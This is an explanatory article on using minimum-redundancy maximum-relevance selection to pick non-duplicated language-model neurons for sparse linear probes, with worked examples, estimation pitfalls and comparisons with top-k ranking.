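# Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection of neurons for sparse probes

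## Sparse probes and the problem of duplicated neurons

Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, or mRMR, is a machine learning method for choosing a few variables out of many. It adds variables one at a time, favoring those that are informative about the target and penalizing overlap with variables already chosen. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they look for the few neurons in a language model that best indicate a concept, such as whether a text is in French. Their usual method ranks neurons individually with no penalty for overlap, so it can select several that carry the same signal. Whether mRMR does better is still partly open. There appears to be no published test comparing the two methods on a language model's neurons, and the case for mRMR rests on closely related comparisons.

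### Neurons and their activations

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Leaving out some normalisation, the MLP multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get an update, which the layer adds back to the vector:

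$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad \text{update} = W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

Each entry of $a$ is a neuron, and its value for a given token is the neuron's activation. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the word "neuron" only for these entries, immediately after the nonlinearity. Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, there is some reason to expect a single entry to be meaningful by itself, but no such reason for an arbitrary mixture of entries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, offer evidence for this. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that sustain subject–verb agreement, and the sets of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets drawn from the MLP's output.

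Many newer models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of $x$ entry by entry. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the product as $h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$ and take the entries of $h$ as the neurons. The smallest model that Gurnee's team studied has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 458,000 neurons.

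A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts a model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents. Nearly all the latents are zero on any one input. Researchers can select latents the same way they select neurons, and "unit" here means either one.

### From a labelled dataset to a k-sparse probe

A researcher looking for French first needs a labelled concept dataset, in which each text has a label $y$ equal to 1 for French and 0 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues built one from European Parliament proceedings, with 28,084 passages of 512 tokens in nine languages. About one in nine passages was French. They averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of a passage, so every passage became a list of numbers, one per neuron. Averaging makes a neuron that fires only on French nouns look much like one that fires on all French words. Parliamentary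 speeches also share a style and a range of topics, and the team warns that a probe might detect those instead of the language.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and turns it into a probability, usually by logistic regression:

$$P(y=1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1a_1 + \dots + w_da_d + c)}}$$

A probe learns its weights $w_j$ and constant $c$ from one part of the dataset and is tested on the remaining passages. A k-sparse probe has at most $k$ nonzero weights, so its prediction depends on at most $k$ neurons.

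Small values of $k$ are attractive because they seem to locate a concept within a model. Herbst and colleagues trained probes with $k$ running from 1 to 64 on 58 concepts. They treat a high score at $k=1$ as a sign that the model has a neuron dedicated to the concept, and they found many such scores in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some parts of each layer on any given token. But a high score at $k=1$ shows only that one neuron is enough, and it would be the same if forty other neurons carried the same signal. Other neurons often do carry it. For two-word phrases such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues usually found one to five neurons in a layer that stood out, yet each of the best fifty classified well on its own.

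### Top-k ranking

Choosing the best $k$ neurons exactly is hard. A layer of that smallest model has 2,048 neurons, which allows roughly $8 \times 10^{21}$ different sets of eight. Researchers therefore mostly use a shortcut. They score each neuron by how far its average activation differs between the two classes,

$$s_j = \big|\,\text{mean}(a_j \mid y=1) - \text{mean}(a_j \mid y=0)\,\big|$$

and keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. They then fit a logistic regression on those neurons alone. This is top-k ranking, and it costs well under a second where an optimising search can take most of a minute. It remains standard. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used it to pick latents for probes on 113 datasets. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes the same procedure for the single best and the five best units, with one refinement: it first divides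 each unit's activation by its typical size when active.

The problem is that the formula scores each neuron separately. If neuron B is an exact copy of neuron A, then $s_B = s_A$, so if A ranks at the top, B does too. Adding random noise to the copy doesn't change this if the noise has the same average in French and in other text. A copy with activations twice as large scores twice as high and outranks the original. Dividing by typical activation size corrects this, but still leaves the two copies side by side at the top. If the top five neurons are copies of one another, a five-neuron probe contains only one signal. Any other score that evaluates neurons one at a time has the same flaw.

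How often this happens in real models has to be measured, but there are enough candidate neurons for it to happen. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares three rules for finding language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which assign 822, 481 and 780 neurons to French. These counts don't show how many neurons are duplicates, since some may respond to French function words and others to names or spelling. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) also found in *Language Arithmetics* that related languages share many of their neurons, so a "French" neuron may also be partly a Spanish one. Still, an eight-neuron probe selects from several hundred candidates, and top-k ranking does nothing to ensure that the eight differ from one another.

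Because the pool is so large, the neurons selected also depend heavily on the method. Across seven languages, two of the three rules picked 4,587 and 2,972 neurons, with only 989 in common. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) makes a similar comparison on an older model, with machine-written text as the concept. One method ranked neurons individually, and the other chose them jointly, using a penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero. Of all the neurons chosen by either method, only 5 to 19 per cent were chosen by both. Part of the mismatch arises because the two sets differed in size. The rest would be expected if many neurons were close substitutes and each method chose different ones, but also if the methods had found different signals.

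### Correlation and mutual information

Talk of copies and overlap needs a measure, and two are in common use. The correlation between two activations says how closely they rise and fall together along a straight line:

$$\rho(a_i, a_j) = \frac{\text{mean}\big[(a_i - \mu_i)(a_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\text{sd}(a_i)\,\text{sd}(a_j)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a neuron's average and sd is its standard deviation. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when one neuron is a perfect copy of the other, even if the copy is scaled up.

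Mutual information says how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities with separate values it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

in bits, and it equals zero exactly when the two are independent. If half the passages are French, the label holds one bit of uncertainty. A neuron that fires on all the French passages and no others supplies the whole bit. One that fires on 90 per cent of the French and 10 per cent of the rest supplies 0.53.

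A neuron's relevance is its mutual information with the label, and the redundancy of two neurons is the mutual information between them. Unlike correlation, mutual information captures relationships of any shape. For example, a neuron might be +1 or −1 with equal odds on French text and 0 on everything else. Its mean is the same for both classes, so its correlation with the label is zero, yet it identifies French perfectly and has a full bit of mutual information with the label. A linear probe on that neuron alone could not make proper use of it, so high relevance does not guarantee a useful input.

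### What a more faithful probe can mean

People who object to duplicated neurons often say that removing them gives a more faithful account of the model. "Faithful" can refer to at least three properties.

Predictive faithfulness means that the probe tracks the concept on new data. This data should include text unlike the training set, because a probe can rely on patterns that happen to hold only in that dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested them after changing the language of the text. An automatic labeller described one of the eight top-ranked latents as responding to materials for scientific experiments, and a probe on only the most relevant latent did slightly better than a probe on all eight.

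Good prediction does not show that a unit represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. Probes on neurons ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 98.8 per cent of the time on average, but the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the target phrase. For units from a transcoder, a learned sparse replacement for the MLP, that text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases.

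Causal faithfulness means that changing the selected units changes the model's behaviour on the concept and little else. The usual test is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero or with an average. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, setting the 780 French neurons to their average for other languages raised the model's loss on French (its average error in predicting the next token) by 1.21. An equally large shift to random neurons in the same layers raised it by 0.02. This is strong evidence for the set as a whole, but a sparse probe would use far fewer than 780 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron to zero and saw loss on French passages rise by 8 per cent in their 70-million-parameter model, but ablating one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised loss by only 0.2 per cent. Duplicate neurons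 that still perform the same function would explain the small effect, but so would a smaller contribution from each neuron, since the larger model has some 43 times as many.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the ranking of neurons that worked best for probing was generally not the one that worked best for changing a model's output.

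Completeness means that the selected set, together with a record of its copies, includes all the units that carry the concept. Sparse probing is inherently weak on completeness because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a search for the sparsest classifier may miss important neurons that are "redundant within the probing dataset". Their remedy is to remove the neurons already found and search again.

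Research on circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour, uses "faithful" and "complete" in different senses. Arora and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task with everything outside the circuit ablated, and complete if performance collapses when the circuit is ablated. On their scores, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Copies matter to both notions of completeness, since a working copy left outside the circuit would preserve the behaviour when the circuit is ablated and raise the score above 0.

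### Three copies and one distinct neuron

An invented example shows how these properties can diverge. The data are 100 French passages and 100 others, and each of four neurons is either on or off. Neurons A, B and C are copies that fire on the same 80 French passages. Neuron D fires on 50 French passages, including the 20 that the copies miss. None of the four fires on the non-French passages. The difference in class means is 0.8 for each copy and 0.5 for D, so top-k ranking with a budget of three selects A, B and C.

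| Neurons in the probe | French passages caught, of 100 | Information about the label | Carriers of French listed, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 0.61 bits | 3 |
| A, D | 100 | 1 bit | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | 1 bit | 4 |

Replacing B and C with D makes the probe smaller and its predictions perfect, but it makes the list of French neurons less complete. Anyone who took A and D to be the model's only French neurons would miss the other two, and anyone who ablated A and D to suppress French might find that B and C preserved most of it. We also can't tell from the activations which copies the rest of the model uses. It might use all three, or only B, in which case the probe has kept the wrong one.

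In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) call a neuron redundant for a task if it lies outside a minimal set that matches full performance. By that definition, B and C are redundant here, regardless of how the model uses them. The definition suits someone who wants a French detector that uses few neurons, for whom A and D are the right pair. Someone who wants to edit the model needs B and C listed alongside A, even if the probe never uses them. A researcher with a budget of $k$ units therefore has to decide both which units to keep and what the selection allows them to say about the model.

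## How the mRMR rule selects neurons

Chris Ding and Hanchuan Peng introduced the mRMR rule in 2003 to select genes. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, and a biologist may want a short list of genes that separates one type of tumour from another. The usual method was top-k ranking by how much each gene's activity differed between the types. Ding and Peng observed that the resulting lists were partly redundant, and they got better classification on five datasets by penalising redundancy. In 2005 Peng, Fuhui Long and Ding expressed the rule in terms of mutual information. They derived it from the more general goal of making the selected set as a whole as informative as possible about the label.

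Genes often act in groups, so several can rise and fall together and carry much the same information about a tumour. Zhang, Ding and Li (2008), in *Gene selection algorithm by combining reliefF and mRMR*, repeat an old maxim that "the m best features are not the best m features". In machine learning, a "feature" is an input variable, such as a gene or a neuron. Samples were also scarce, and one of their datasets covers 3,226 genes in only 22 breast cancer samples. With 30 genes and a standard classifier, ranking by mutual information classified 16 of the 22 samples correctly and mRMR classified 21. On the three other datasets where they ran both methods, mRMR improved accuracy by less than two percentage points or not at all, and with a second classifier it did slightly worse than ranking on two of the three.

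As with genes, there are thousands of candidate neurons and many of them overlap, but examples are much more plentiful. The French dataset has 28,084 passages for a model with 12,288 neurons. A geneticist needs a short list partly because 22 patients can't support a long one, whereas interpretability researchers choose to keep $k$ small to locate a concept. If a duplicate wastes a place in a sparse probe, they could raise $k$, but they would then have a longer list to interpret.

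### The set objective

Write $X_i$ for the activation of unit $i$, $Y$ for the concept label and $S$ for the set of $k$ selected units. The mRMR objective is to find the set that maximises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} I(X_i;Y)\;-\;\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} I(X_i;X_j)$$

The first term is the average relevance of the selected units and the second is their average redundancy. Top-k ranking by mutual information maximises the first term and ignores the second. As written, the double sum also includes each unit's information about itself, which is its entropy (its total uncertainty). These entropy terms matter less as $k$ grows.

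A more direct goal would be to maximise $I(S;Y)$, the information that all $k$ neurons together give about the label, but estimating it takes too much data. If a researcher sorts each activation into ten levels, eight neurons have 100 million possible combinations, and 28,084 passages would leave nearly all of them empty. Two neurons have only 100 combinations, so the mRMR rule works entirely with pairs, either a neuron and the label or two neurons.

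Even with only pairwise comparisons, finding the best set is hard. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (Naylor, Poignard and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as a yes-or-no choice for each feature. There are too many combinations to try them all, so almost everyone builds the set one unit at a time.

### The greedy algorithm

Given the units already in $S$, the next pick is the unit outside $S$ with the highest value of

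$$I(X_i;Y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} I(X_i;X_j)$$

For $d$ candidates and a budget of $k$, the procedure is as follows.

1. Estimate the relevance $I(X_i;Y)$ of every candidate.
2. Put the most relevant unit in $S$, and give every other unit a running total $R_i = 0$.
3. For each remaining unit, estimate its mutual information with the unit that just joined $S$, and add the result to $R_i$.
4. Score each remaining unit as $I(X_i;Y) - R_i/|S|$, and move the highest scorer into $S$.
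5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until $S$ has $k$ units.

The researcher then fits a logistic regression probe to the selected units, as after top-k ranking. The probe plays no part in the selection, which is why *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) classes mRMR as a filter rather than a method that chooses features by training a classifier on them.

A small invented example shows the steps. It has four new neurons, and all the values are in bits.

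| Neuron | Relevance | Redundancy with A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | – | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | – | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | – | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | – |

Neurons A and B are near-copies of each other. With a budget of three, top-k ranking selects A, B and C. The greedy rule also selects A first, but its later selections differ.

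| Pick | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A (0.50) |
| Second | 0.48 − 0.90 = −0.42 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 | C |
| Third | 0.48 − (0.90 + 0.12)/2 = −0.03 | – | 0.20 − (0.02 + 0.15)/2 = 0.115 | D |

The mRMR set is A, C and D. B drops from second place to last because A may already contain almost all of B's information about the label. The choice of C over D is much closer, and an error of slightly more than 0.02 bits in one estimate would reverse it. The table also doesn't show that A, C and D predict the concept better than A, B and C. That depends on how the neurons behave together within each class, which the mRMR score leaves out.

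### What the selection costs

Selecting $k$ neurons from $d$ takes $d$ relevance estimates and slightly fewer than $(k-1)d$ redundancy estimates, so the work grows in proportion to $kd$. Selecting eight neurons from 12,288 takes 12,288 relevance estimates and 85,988 redundancy estimates. A full table of redundancies for the same model would need about 75 million. Without the running total, every average would have to be recomputed from scratch at each step, which would take about four times as many redundancy estimates for a set of eight.

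The original software was less efficient. Zhang, Ding and Li couldn't get results from it on any of their three datasets with more than 12,000 genes, which they attributed to limited memory. They instead shortlisted 150 genes with another score, ReliefF, and then applied an mRMR-style rule to the shortlist. ReliefF rates a gene by how well its values separate a sample from similar samples in other classes, and it doesn't explicitly penalize overlap between genes.

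Shortlisting is risky when many neurons are near-copies of each other. Llama 3.1 8B has several hundred candidate French neurons, and if near-copies filled most of a shortlist of 150, a weaker but distinct neuron like D could be excluded before mRMR runs. Shortlists are also less necessary now, because a single machine can run mRMR on all of the model's neurons. Selecting eight of the roughly 458,000 takes about 3.2 million redundancy estimates, each requiring one pass over the stored activations of two neurons.

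### What greedy search guarantees

The rule first selects the most relevant unit, then repeatedly adds the unit with the best score at that point. The selections are nested, so the first four units in a list of eight are the ones the rule would have chosen with a budget of four. One run therefore gives a researcher probes of every size up to $k$.

The greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the best set, because it never removes a neuron it has selected. In the four-neuron example with a budget of two, it selects A and C, which have an average relevance of 0.40 and a redundancy of 0.10, a difference of 0.30. A and D are the better pair, with an average relevance of 0.35 and a redundancy of 0.02, a difference of 0.33. The greedy step misses this pair because it counts both relevance and redundancy in full, while averaging over the pair halves each neuron's relevance but not the redundancy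 between them.

This result depends on the averaging method. The formula with $k^2$ also halves the overlap, and if the neurons have equal entropy, it puts A and C ahead by 0.01. From the third pick on, the usual greedy rule penalises redundancy less than that formula, which is the objective it approximates. Again assuming equal entropies, the rule would have to multiply its redundancy term by $2|S|/(|S|+1)$ to increase the objective as much as possible at each step. This factor is 4/3 at the third pick and approaches 2 as the set grows.

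Peña and Nilsson's *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification* gives a more general negative result about prediction itself. It shows that if subsets of features are ranked by the lowest error any classifier could reach with them, any order is possible as long as adding a feature never increases the error. Only an exhaustive search over the sets of size $k$ is therefore certain to find the best one. This result concerns the worst case, and selecting neurons may well be easier.

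mRMR can also fail because it scores each unit's relevance to the label separately. *Higher Order Mutual Information Approximation for Feature Selection* (Wu, Gupta and Bajaj, 2016) describes a case in which two variables are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is 1 exactly when they match. The two variables together determine the label, but each alone has zero relevance, so mRMR would never select either one for its relevance. This matters little for a sparse linear probe, because no weighted sum of the two activations can detect a match either.

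Greedy search can also run backwards, starting with all the candidates and discarding one at a time, as *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information* describes. Reducing 12,288 neurons to eight this way would take over twelve thousand rounds. Naylor and colleagues instead replace each yes-or-no choice with a weight of zero or more, and adjust all the weights together under a penalty that pushes small ones to zero. If two features overlap strongly, the method tends to shrink one of their weights to zero. It uses other measures of dependence in place of mutual information, and the user sets a tolerated rate of false discoveries instead of $k$. In their tests, it performed about as well as an established alternative and selected fewer features.

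### How much weight redundancy gets

The idea of subtracting redundancy is older than mRMR. Roberto Battiti proposed a rule in 1994 called mutual information feature selection, or MIFS, which scores each candidate as

$$I(X_i;Y)-\beta\sum_{j\in S} I(X_i;X_j)$$

The user chooses the weight $\beta$. Setting it to 0 gives top-k ranking by mutual information, and larger values penalise overlap more. Brown and colleagues report that Battiti often got the best results with $\beta = 1$ but had no strong theory to explain why. mRMR differs only in setting $\beta$ to $1/|S|$, which turns the sum into an average and removes the need to choose a value.

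With $\beta = 1$, MIFS and mRMR agree on the first two picks, since the sum has only one term at the second. After that, the MIFS penalty keeps growing as neurons are added. Suppose a probe already has eight neurons, and a ninth candidate has a relevance of 0.20 and shares 0.03 bits with each of them. MIFS scores it 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, which ranks it below a dead neuron that never fires and scores 0. Under mRMR, the same candidate scores 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

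Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Selecting Features via Information Theoretic Lower Bounds*, warn that summed penalties can outweigh relevance in this way. They didn't test MIFS, but they tested a related rule that sums both the redundancy penalty and a bonus for overlap within classes. On eight general-purpose datasets, a simple classifier had an average error of 17.2 per cent with that rule, 12.4 per cent with mRMR and 15.7 per cent with ranking alone. Because the rule includes the bonus, this is only indirect evidence about MIFS, but it suggests that a badly scaled penalty can be worse than no penalty.

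Averaging has a cost too, and it falls exactly where duplicated neurons are the concern. As the set grows, overlap with any one member counts for less. In the four-neuron example, B scored −0.42 at the second pick and −0.03 at the third. Once A, C and D are all in the set, its score is

$$0.48-\frac{0.90+0.12+0.03}{3}=0.13$$

B is still just as close a copy of A, but it would now score higher than a completely distinct neuron with a relevance of 0.10. MIFS with $\beta = 1$ would still give it a score of −0.57. So mRMR delays selecting near-copies but may select them later, particularly when relevant and distinct candidates run out. In an eight-neuron probe, the last neurons selected are therefore more likely to be near-copies than the first.

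The average also understates how much a candidate overlaps with the whole set. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a unit's mean redundancy with the members of $S$ is at most its largest redundancy with any one member, which is at most its redundancy with all of them together. For example, if two independent neurons each fire half the time and a third fires whenever either of them does, the third adds nothing once the other two are in the probe. Its redundancy with the pair is 0.81 bits, which is all the information it has, but its redundancy with each one separately averages only 0.31 bits. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose subtracting the largest redundancy instead of the average. In the four-neuron example, this would keep B's score at −0.42 however many neurons joined the set.

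A researcher can also stop before reaching $k$. RDocumentation describes an mRMR function for the programming language R with an option to exclude features with negative scores, meaning those whose redundancy exceeds their relevance. With this option, $k$ becomes the maximum number of features selected. The option would have excluded B at the third pick even if D had not been available, but it would not exclude B at the fourth.

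There is no strong reason to subtract exactly one bit of relevance for each bit of average redundancy. Ooi, Chetty and Teng, in *Differential prioritization between relevance and redundancy in correlation-based feature selection techniques*, question this equal weighting for gene data with several classes, and the same question applies to neurons. If we multiply the redundancy term by a number $\lambda$, the second pick in the example is B for any $\lambda$ below 0.225, C from there up to 1.25, and D above that. Ordinary mRMR fixes $\lambda$ at 1. A researcher could instead try several values and compare the resulting probes on held-out passages, although the rule would lose some of the simplicity of having no settings.

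### Dividing relevance by redundancy

The quotient form of mRMR divides the two quantities instead of subtracting them:

$$\frac{I(X_i;Y)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} I(X_i;X_j)}$$

In the example, A still comes first, since there is nothing yet to divide by. At the second pick, B scores 0.48/0.90 = 0.53, C scores 0.30/0.10 = 3 and D scores 0.20/0.02 = 10, so the quotient form selects D, whereas the difference form selected C. At the third pick, C scores 0.30/0.125 = 2.4 and B scores about 1.03, so the quotient form selects C. Both forms select the same three neurons, but a probe limited to two neurons would use A and D under the quotient form and A and C under the difference form.

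D scores highest because a ratio is very sensitive to small redundancies. D's redundancy with A is only 0.08 bits lower than C's, but that makes the divisor five times smaller. Such small values are also hard to estimate. If D's true redundancy were 0.01 or 0.03 instead of 0.02, its ratio score would be 20 or 6.7, while its difference score would change by only 0.01.

This is a particular problem for sparse-autoencoder latents, many of which fire on very few inputs. A latent's mutual information with anything cannot exceed its own entropy, so a latent that almost never fires has tiny relevance and tiny redundancy. With a relevance of 0.001 and a redundancy of 0.00005, such a latent would score 20 under the quotient form and rank above D, despite being nearly useless to a probe. Under the difference form, it would score about 0.001. Discarding latents with very low relevance before applying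 the quotient form helps avoid this problem.

One practical advantage of the quotient form is that it still works when relevance and redundancy are on different scales. The documentation for *MRMR*, a tool in the Python library Feature-engine, offers both the difference and quotient forms, either with mutual information or with an F-statistic for relevance and correlation for redundancy. An F-statistic compares the gap between the class averages with the spread inside each class, and it grows with the number of examples. Over 28,084 passages, a neuron whose correlation with the label is 0.5 has an F-statistic of about 9,400. Correlation never exceeds 1, so subtracting it from a number that large changes almost nothing, and the difference form with these measures would select practically the same neurons as top-k ranking.

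## Measuring relevance and redundancy on activations

A researcher has to estimate relevance and redundancy from recorded activations, so the neurons selected depend on the choice of activations and the scoring method.

### Tokens and layers

Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over a passage, which suits a concept like French that is present throughout. For labels on single words, such as parts of speech, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* uses the last token of each word. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict whether Llama 2 7B was about to make up an answer, so they recorded activations at the last token of the query. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the only position that can draw on the whole query.

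Averaging also makes the data less sparse. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand is almost always zero, but its average over a 512-token passage is above zero in about 40 per cent of passages if the firings are independent. Averaging can change redundancy too. Two latents that respond to different French words never fire on the same token, yet their passage averages may rise and fall together. A researcher should therefore measure redundancy on the same values that the probe will use.

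The best layer depends on the concept. Ji's team found that later layers predicted made-up answers better, and they contrast this with earlier work on detecting lies, where middle layers did best. Pooling all the layers avoids the choice but adds more near-copies. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* reports that about 95 per cent of clusters of similar units lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. In the second half of OLMo-2's layers, *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) found one pattern across layers with almost four times the weight of the next. Both results concern the vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer only adds to that vector, so neighbouring layers will share some similarity. MLP neurons don't carry their values forward in this way, so pooling them across layers may add fewer near-copies.

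### Candidates and data splits

A unit whose activation never changes carries no information and can be dropped immediately. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a neuron as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across a whole dataset. About 21.5 per cent of neurons in the first block of Phi-2 were dead, but only 0.05 per cent in the first block of Llama 2 7B and none in the Qwen 2.5 models. This filter therefore removes almost nothing from models like the last two. It matters more for sparse-autoencoder latents. If a latent fires on only a handful of training passages, its relevance and redundancy scores are both unreliable, so it is sensible to require a minimum number of firings.

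Filtering by activation size is riskier. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, estimated how much the loss of Llama 3.1 8B would rise if each MLP neuron were removed individually. The top 1 per cent of neurons in a layer typically accounted for more than half of the layer's total estimated rise, and they overlapped only weakly with the neurons with the largest activations.

Neuron selection must not use the test data. Even if none of a model's 12,288 neurons had any link to the label, the most correlated neuron would have a correlation with the label of about 0.13 across 1,000 passages, or about 0.28 across 200. If the test passages are used to choose that neuron, this chance correlation will inflate the test score. A safe procedure computes all relevance and redundancy scores and fits the probe's weights on the training passages, chooses the layer and $k$ on the validation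 passages, and uses the test passages only once, at the end. Passages from the same document should go in the same set, because they share topics and wording.

A random split still can't show whether a probe depends on the source of the texts. Ji and colleagues trained a small network on one layer's activations in translation tasks. It was right 73.8 per cent of the time on new translation datasets but only 37.5 per cent on question answering. This is why a second test set from a different source is worth having.

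### Ways to score relevance and redundancy

The most direct way to estimate mutual information is to sort each activation into bins and count. With bins of equal width, one outlier can badly distort the estimate. If a latent's activations mostly lie between 0 and 5 but once reach 100, each of ten equal bins is 10 wide. Nearly every firing then falls into the same bin as the zeros, and the latent appears to have almost no information about the concept. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe this problem in a related task, judging how well a written description predicts a latent's activations. They instead use quantile bins, each holding an equal share of the examples.

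Quantile bins fail in a different way when most values are zero. For a latent that fires on 5 per cent of passages, all nine boundaries between ten quantile bins fall at zero. Depending on how the software treats ties, it may separate the zeros from the other values or put all the passages in one bin. A better scheme gives the zeros their own bin and divides only the nonzero values into quantiles. As Singh and Sajjad point out, neurons in models such as Llama and Phi-2 may never be exactly zero, so their "off" bin has to be a small range around zero.

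Nearest-neighbour estimates use the distances between each example and its closest neighbours instead of bins. Ji's team used such an estimate to pick eight units from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, but scored each unit separately, with no redundancy penalty. The method assumes that values vary continuously. When 95 per cent of them are exactly zero, most examples are at distance zero from their neighbours, and the estimate depends on how the software breaks ties.

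The F-statistic and Pearson correlation are much faster to compute, since they need only averages, variances and products. Pearson correlation over tokens is still used, for example in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) to match neurons between separately trained models. For a two-class label, the F-statistic and absolute correlation with the label rank neurons identically. Both measures miss nonlinear relationships, and a few extreme activations can dominate them.

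Correlation also understates the overlap between units that fire at different rates. If one latent fires on 10 per cent of passages and another fires only on a tenth of those, each with constant strength, their correlation is just 0.30. Zhang and Wang found that in 15.3 per cent of latent pairs with closely aligned output directions, one latent's firing positions lay largely inside the other's.

Redundancy for a linear probe should be measured with the absolute value of the correlation between units. The probe can flip a unit's sign with a negative weight, so the negative of a selected unit adds no more than a copy would. Averaging signed correlations would treat that negated unit as less redundant than an uncorrelated one.

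Rank correlation replaces each activation with its position in the sorted list, which removes the influence of outliers and captures any steadily rising relationship. When units are mostly zero, tied values must share their average rank. If the software instead ranks ties in dataset order, two latents that each fire on 5 per cent of passages, but never on the same ones, will have a correlation of about 0.8.

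Model-based importance measures relevance using a trained classifier. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees and scores each feature by how much it helps them separate the classes. Trees depend only on the order of a feature's values, so outliers have little effect. But when two features are copies of each other, the trees tend to use each in some of the splits. This divides the importance between them, so both can look less relevant than either would alone. A latent that is nearly always zero also has few values to split on, which tends to lower its score.

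### Uber's comparison of the fast forms

The largest practical comparison of these options comes from marketing. In *Maximum Relevance and Minimum Redundancy Feature Selection Methods*, Zhao, Anand and Wang (2019) tested seven mRMR variants and ranking by random-forest importance alone, to choose a method for a system at Uber. Three datasets described 100,000 to a million users with 100 to 1,300 features each, labelled by whether they took up another product. The fourth was synthetic, with 10 informative features, 40 combinations of those features and 20 irrelevant ones. On the real data, they repeated the selection inside each of four training splits and tested the resulting classifiers on the remaining users.

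The scores below are AUC values for logistic regression, the usual classifier for a sparse probe. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Selection score | Synthetic, 5 features | Dataset 1, 10 features | Dataset 2, 10 features | Dataset 3, 10 features | Longest run, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, difference | 0.711 | 0.649 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 2,732 |
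| Mutual information, quotient | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.784 | 0.802 | 2,380 |
| F-statistic minus correlation | 0.716 | 0.674 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 31 |
| F-statistic over correlation | 0.727 | 0.688 | 0.798 | 0.805 | 31 |
| Forest importance over correlation | 0.725 | 0.655 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 241 |
| Forest importance alone | 0.715 | 0.651 | 0.778 | 0.802 | 429 |

Dividing the F-statistic by correlation gave the best or nearly the best results throughout and was among the fastest methods, and Uber adopted it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of mutual information to the difficulty of estimating the features' distributions. They also tried a nonlinear measure in place of correlation, but it took up to 4,699 seconds and brought no consistent gain.

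Comparing the third and fourth rows of the table nearly isolates the effect of the redundancy penalty. Because the F-statistics are much larger than the correlations, the difference form is nearly the same as ranking by F-statistic alone. Dividing by correlation penalises overlap, and it raised AUC by 0.011, 0.014, 0.017 and 0.001. The F-statistic quotient's advantage over forest importance alone was also clearest for small sets. With 30 features from the first dataset, forest importance alone scored slightly higher, at 0.709 against 0.707. Sparse probes use small sets, which favours the penalty, but the gains were modest and came from customer records rather than neurons.

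### Scale and estimation error

In the fast difference form, replacing the F-statistic with the absolute correlation between unit and label fixes the mismatch in scale, because both scores then run from 0 to 1.

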